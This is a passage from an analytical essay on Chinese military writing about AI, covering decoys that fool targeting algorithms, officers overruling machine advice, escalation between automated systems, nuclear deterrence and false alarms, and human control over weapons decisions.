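The proposed remedy is for officers to practice spotting and overriding bad advice in simulations to which instructors add deception, and in wargames that combine people and machines. Follow-up commentary proposed that instructors see when an officer overrules a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why.

But overruling an algorithm takes time, and AI was supposed to save time. PLA Daily (2021) put the decision cycle at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. It reported that by 2020 drones in Nagorno-Karabakh were finding and striking targets almost in real time. These figures probably mix the planning of large operations with strikes on single targets, but they show the speed PLA writers expect. A five-minute check would add about 0.1 per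 cent to a three-day cycle but 50 per cent to a ten-minute one. For a drone that strikes on sight, the check would take longer than the rest of the process. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao added to the pressure in the same newspaper in June 2026, writing that floods of information can create new kinds of fog and that commanders must learn to decide before the picture is complete.

Officers can also overrule the machine too often. Suppose that a machine gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and that a well-trained officer catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. The officer stops 40 mistakes but makes 95 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 105. If enemy deception makes 300 of the recommendations bad, the same officer cuts the total from 300 to 130. With these invented figures, and if both kinds of error are equally harmful, overruling reduces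 the harm only when more than about 11 per cent of the recommendations are bad. Missing a deception may do far more harm than rejecting good advice, as Blue found at Zhurihe, and that would lower the threshold. But an officer who encounters deception in every exercise will probably distrust the machine too much in war, so training also needs many runs in which the machine is right.

Human review may also fail to catch decoys, because officers see the data only after machines have sifted it. In October 2026, Yang Lan proposed in PLA Daily that people keep the final say over plans and major deployments while machines sift the mass of battlefield data. If decoys fool the machines, a commander may find the resulting plan sensible because the phantom batteries are already on his map. A PLA Daily article of November 2026 came close to this point, observing that technology had hidden uncertainty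 in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. Another, in December, argued that humans have the advantage in understanding complex situations, judging values and bearing responsibility. These strengths would do little to help an officer tell an inflatable gun from a real one. For that, officers need access to the raw images and to sources that the enemy has not thought to fake.

### Whether deception favours the weaker side

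Some PLA writers see an opportunity in the complexity of a stronger enemy's systems. Zhao Xiangang, writing on the same PLA Daily page as Xu and Shi, urged the PLA to collect an opponent's weak points in a "vulnerability library". He cited a claim that a network's power grows with the square of its number of nodes, and another that its complexity grows with the cube. Doubling the nodes would then make the network four times as powerful but eight times as complex, and an attacker could do great damage with little effort. Both claims are rules of thumb rather than measurements, and extra nodes can also provide backups.

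The argument from cost is stronger. If 10 real guns stand among 30 perfect decoys, on average only one missile in four is aimed at a real gun. The attacker uses the rest on decoys made with rubber and heaters, which cost the defender little.

The usual reply is that an attacker with more varied sensors will see through the decoys. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, in PLA Daily in November 2026, expected algorithms to rate the reliability of information automatically by comparing features and looking for anomalies. If one sensor recognizes half of the decoys and never rejects a real gun, the share of shots that go to real guns rises from 25 to 40 per cent. A second, independent sensor of the same quality raises it to about 57 per cent, and a third to about 73. The sensors must be independent, because three that can all be deceived in the same way are no better than one. Even so, a decoy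 that must deceive radar, infrared and cameras together costs more to build and is harder to move. The defender can respond by making real guns look like decoys, so that software that rejects targets too readily will reject real guns as well.

Testing also helps, because engineers can find and repair weaknesses before the enemy finds them. US research programmes include GARD, on resistance to adversarial inputs, and TrojAI, on detecting backdoors. Singer and Graham still fear a "deception gap" if American forces do not train against an opponent equipped with decoys and AI. The PLA may be worse placed. The main defences against deception are good data, high-end sensors, and rigorous testing and evaluation, and Chinese experts surveyed in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, worried that the PLA was weak in all three.

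Deception therefore seems to favour the side that is hiding more than the side that is weaker. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would want to hide its ships and launchers from American sensors while hunting for Taiwan's mobile missiles. Chang, writing for Taiwan's navy, wants its commanders to use AI tools within "mission command", in which subordinates act on a commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders. Units that can move and set out decoys on their own initiative would be harder for the PLA's software to track, and a strike on one headquarters would not stop them.

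## Machine-speed escalation and human control

Some PLA writers expect better algorithms to let commanders escalate a war in exact steps and stop when they choose, while others expect the same algorithms to speed up the fighting until nobody can control it.

### War control and the foresight it needs

War control is the PLA's term for regulating a war's intensity and scope so precisely that it serves political aims without escalating out of control. The Academy of Military Science set out the idea in the 2013 edition of its *Science of Military Strategy*, which called for leaders to adjust a war's aims, means, scale, tempo and duration during the fighting to get a favourable result with fairly small losses. The Academy reasoned that decades of growth had made China stronger in war but less able to bear the damage, because it had more to lose.

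The Academy set four limits. A war must not threaten China's survival, create crises both at home and abroad, cost so much that it fundamentally harms the economy, or keep the country from reaching its development goals. The Academy did not quantify these limits, and whether a war stays within them depends partly on the enemy. The damage to the economy, for example, will depend on how many missiles the enemy fires in return, not just on how many a commander decides to fire.

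Wang and Dotson read the theory as treating carefully measured escalation, within limits, as a safe and effective tool of policy. In a serious crisis, the Academy was willing to use limited "warning" strikes and information attacks to make an opponent back down. It cited the 1958 shelling of Kinmen, an island under Taiwan's control, as a successful use of brinkmanship. But the US Air Force had planned to answer an attack on the island with nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, and the crisis stayed limited partly because President Eisenhower told it to rely on conventional bombs at first.

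Wang and Dotson also describe a shift in PLA writing from controlling one's own forces to controlling both sides. A commander would attack the enemy's weapons and information systems to narrow its choices. This could backfire, because an enemy that has lost its radars and data links is less able to see that the attack was limited and less able to control its own units.

To escalate in measured steps, a commander has to foresee how the enemy will react to each one. Wang and Dotson thought this was beyond human ability and argued that Li Minghai's algorithm game seemed to offer that foresight. They cautioned that neither idea was doctrine in that form. War control appeared in an authoritative book, but the PLA had not explicitly written it into its operational doctrine.

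Prediction might work better here than in the hunt for a hidden launcher, because a government in a crisis often wants its rival to know exactly what it will not tolerate, while a launcher crew wants to be unpredictable. But governments also bluff, and may not know their own limits until a strike has killed their people. More specifically, an article from NDU Press (2023), the US National Defense University's publisher, found that Chinese writings on deterrence do not assess which actions an adversary might see as escalation, and that little research examines how the United States would interpret the PLA's introduction of AI. The Academy itself wrote in 2013 that the fog and friction of war would persist despite advances in technology.

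### Combat too fast for people

In 2017 Kania reported that some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought to keep up. Commanders would then have to leave most decisions to machines. This expectation seems consistent with PLA Daily's figures, which show the decision cycle shrinking from about three days in 1991 to near real time in 2020.

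Political decisions have not sped up to match the pace of combat. Despite the speed of its drone strikes, the war in Nagorno-Karabakh lasted 44 days, and the two governments agreed to several ceasefires before one held. Leaders could therefore still have time to think even if tactics reach a singularity. The danger is greater if a fast tactical strike destroys something whose loss leaders feel they must respond to at once, such as a radar that warns of nuclear attack.

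Li Shihua and two co-authors, who published those figures in PLA Daily, wrote that the more autonomy a machine has, the greater the potential risk. They expected the risks to be incalculable and hard to control if much of the fighting took place between unmanned systems.

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei had given a fuller list in the same newspaper on 7 May 2020. They named five risks:

- Competition: armies will field AI before it is dependable because no great power dares to fall behind. Xu and Yang call this a prisoner's dilemma.
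- Reliability: several AI systems on one battlefield can interfere with each other and cause accidents, and poisoned data can mislead them.
- Autonomy: human supervision may weaken or disappear, first in tactics and eventually in strategy.
- Diversification: cheap unmanned weapons and low casualties make war easier to start, and a rival may mistake a scouting drone for an attack.
- Proliferation: military AI is mostly software with civilian uses, so governments will struggle to keep it from terrorists.

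Xu and Yang argue that autonomy encourages pre-emption. They imagine a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war begins, AI locks on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans fast, precise strikes. Because AI speeds up one side's decisions, the other side has less time to respond. Each side fears being caught unprepared and becomes more inclined to strike first. They add that if machines also make the strategic decisions, a misjudgement could be devastating.

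Lack of time is not enough to make striking first sensible, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would lose 60 units in a war if it struck first, 100 if the enemy did, and nothing if there were peace. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that the enemy is about to attack, so striking first reduces its expected loss only if that chance is above 60 per cent. If the country protected its forces well enough to cut its loss from an enemy first strike to 65, the threshold would rise to 92 per cent. Speed would still do harm in the second case, because leaders would have less time to find out how likely an attack is, but most of the danger comes from forces that cannot survive a first strike.

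PLA writers Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao called attack the most effective protection and urged pre-emptive long-range strikes on enemy bases, ports and airfields. They were discussing how to protect troops once a war had begun, but an enemy who expected such strikes would have a reason to strike first.

### When two automated systems answer each other

Another example with invented numbers separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules that machines follow. Two automated systems answer each other's attacks every 30 seconds, so they exchange 20 replies in the ten minutes an officer needs to review the exchange. If each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the last, the attacks become about 38 times as strong (1.2²⁰), but if each is 0.9 times as strong, they fall to about an eighth of their original strength (0.9²⁰).

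The response rules therefore determine whether the exchange escalates, and at machine speed there is no time to correct them. Under the first rule, with one reply every ten minutes, the level would rise by only a fifth during the officer's review and would take three hours and 20 minutes to grow 38-fold. Real forces would eventually run short of missiles or targets, so no exchange could keep growing exponentially for long.

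Whether an exchange escalates depends on both sides' systems. If one system answers each attack with *a* times its strength and the other with *b* times, each full round multiplies the strength of the attacks by *a* × *b*, and the exchange grows whenever that product is above 1. Even if one system's multiplier is 0.9, the exchange will grow if the other's is above about 1.11. This is a problem for war control because a commander who has chosen a restrained rule must also know the enemy's rule to predict whether the exchange will grow.

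Sensing errors can cause escalation that nobody programmed. Suppose two systems are each set to respond with 0.95 times the force they detect, but both overestimate every attack by 10 per cent. The real multiplier is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so after 20 replies the level of force is about 2.4 times higher, although both sides intended to de-escalate. Decoys flying among real drones could easily cause an error of this size.

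A cap on escalation would help. If the systems in the first example needed human approval to go above twice the starting level, they would stop at the fourth reply, about two minutes in. Stock exchanges use a similar device. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a sudden fall in US share prices, a five-second pause in the main futures market helped to stop the fall. But no authority can make opposing armies pause together, as an exchange can with its traders. A side that stops alone may lose its remaining launchers while its officers confer, so it has a reason to set the cap high or leave it out.

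### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance", 2020), the Chinese civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argue in detail that AI leaves nuclear deterrence stable. They start from the definition of strategic stability, under which neither side has a reason to launch a nuclear attack if the other can survive it and strike back. They argue that AI would upset this only if it helped an attacker destroy the other side's weapons on the ground or at sea, or stop them in flight.

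Jia and Wang think physical limits would prevent AI from eliminating a great power's ability to retaliate. Drones with conventional warheads cannot break hardened silos or find every mobile launcher in the mountains of a large country, and underwater drones are too few to track every missile submarine. AI can interpret a sensor's signal, but it cannot help if the sensor detects nothing. Missile defence might recognize targets better, but it would still need fast and expensive interceptors. Jia and Wang conclude that no great power would gain a reason to strike first.

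This is a good answer to Xu and Yang on nuclear forces, but it is weaker if leaders doubt that their own weapons are safe from attack, because a government may act on a mistaken belief that an enemy has found its launchers.

Jia and Wang argue that AI also makes conventional war between great powers less likely, because each side would be better able to destroy the command centres, airfields and carriers on which the other's forces depend, and both would see that a war would ruin them. But they also write that a force stops working when it loses enough of these nodes. If so, the side that fires first might escape much of the reply. They describe drone swarms that could survive such an attack and strike back, but only as a long-term possibility. Until then, the vulnerability they count on for deterrence also gives each side a reason to strike early.

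They concede that a country whose conventional forces are in relative decline might gamble on its nuclear advantage, and that a conventional fight might accidentally draw in nuclear forces. For the second risk, they cite Zhao Tong and Li Bin's example of an American underwater drone that is hunting Chinese attack submarines but could also threaten submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Beijing might fear for its deterrent and respond forcefully, and Washington might take the response as a provocation.

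In *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, Kania (2019) found that Chinese strategists worry mostly about false negatives in nuclear warning, in which their systems miss a real attack. They have had less experience than the Americans and Russians with false positives, in which a system reports an attack that isn't happening. AI could make both errors rarer by combining data from many sensors, but it might also produce more false alarms because engineers have very little relevant data to train it on.

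Even a very small error rate matters in nuclear warning software. Software that checked for an attack once a minute would make about 526,000 checks a year. With one false alarm per million checks, it would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. No country has launched a nuclear attack since 1945, so any alarm since then would have been false. Making the software more sensitive, to reduce the risk of missing an attack, would normally produce more false alarms.

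A false alarm is much less dangerous if leaders can wait to see whether anything explodes. Jia and Wang assume that they can, because a country with a secure ability to retaliate does not need to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. Kania found signs that the PLA wanted at least the option. Its writers had begun to stress "rapid reaction", and the 2015 edition of the National Defense University's strategy textbook called for missile units to stay on high alert at all times. The US Defense Department has since reported that the PLA is working towards a launch-on-warning posture called "early warning counterstrike". Under that posture, a false alarm from an AI system could affect nuclear stability even if AI did not make missile silos more vulnerable, because leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to launch.

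Kania also saw reasons for reassurance. China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, although she noted that new submarines might have to carry warheads on patrol. In all likelihood, only Xi could authorize a nuclear attack. She found no clear evidence that the PLA had put AI into its nuclear command system, but her assessment dates from 2019.

Chinese specialists have voiced similar fears in their own journals. Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 for a CSET study, focusing on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building and using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and most of the others came from defence companies and civilian universities. Many of the writers doubted that AI could be trusted in war. They feared that it would start or escalate conflicts, kill civilians or fire on its own side. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation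 of Conflict* quotes Bresnick's summary that many Chinese experts fear "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation, even to nuclear war.

Bresnick selected articles about obstacles, so they cannot show how common these doubts are in China. He also warns that some authors knew little about secret programmes and that censorship may have removed blunter criticism. But the articles were written in Chinese for other specialists, which makes them better evidence of real worry than statements at international conferences.

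### Who keeps the final say

Militaries say a person is "in the loop" if they approve each decision and "on the loop" if they supervise and can intervene. Kania suggested in 2017 that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop altogether if doing so gave it a speed advantage. The PLA's distrust of its own officers' judgement makes this plausible, but that distrust has also led it to keep important decisions at the top. The Party insists on commanding the army, so it also has good reason to be wary of software it cannot explain.

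Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the Academy of Military Science, took the opposite position in 2024, insisting that people must keep authority over AI in war. His rank and former post give the statement some weight, and it fits the official preference for central control. But he has also represented China at international security meetings, where promising human control is good diplomacy. He Lei was stating what ought to happen, while Kania was predicting what the PLA might accept under pressure, so neither statement shows how much freedom the PLA's machines actually have.

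The principle also leaves largely undefined how a person would exercise authority in a fast exchange. If replies come every 30 seconds and a supervisor needs ten minutes to understand the fight, he is only nominally on the loop. He could still have real control if he had set the response rule and the cap beforehand and tested them against an opponent with different ones.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting in Lima. This rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It does not cover conventional weapons or rule out AI that warns a president of an attack and recommends a response, and it has no means of verification.
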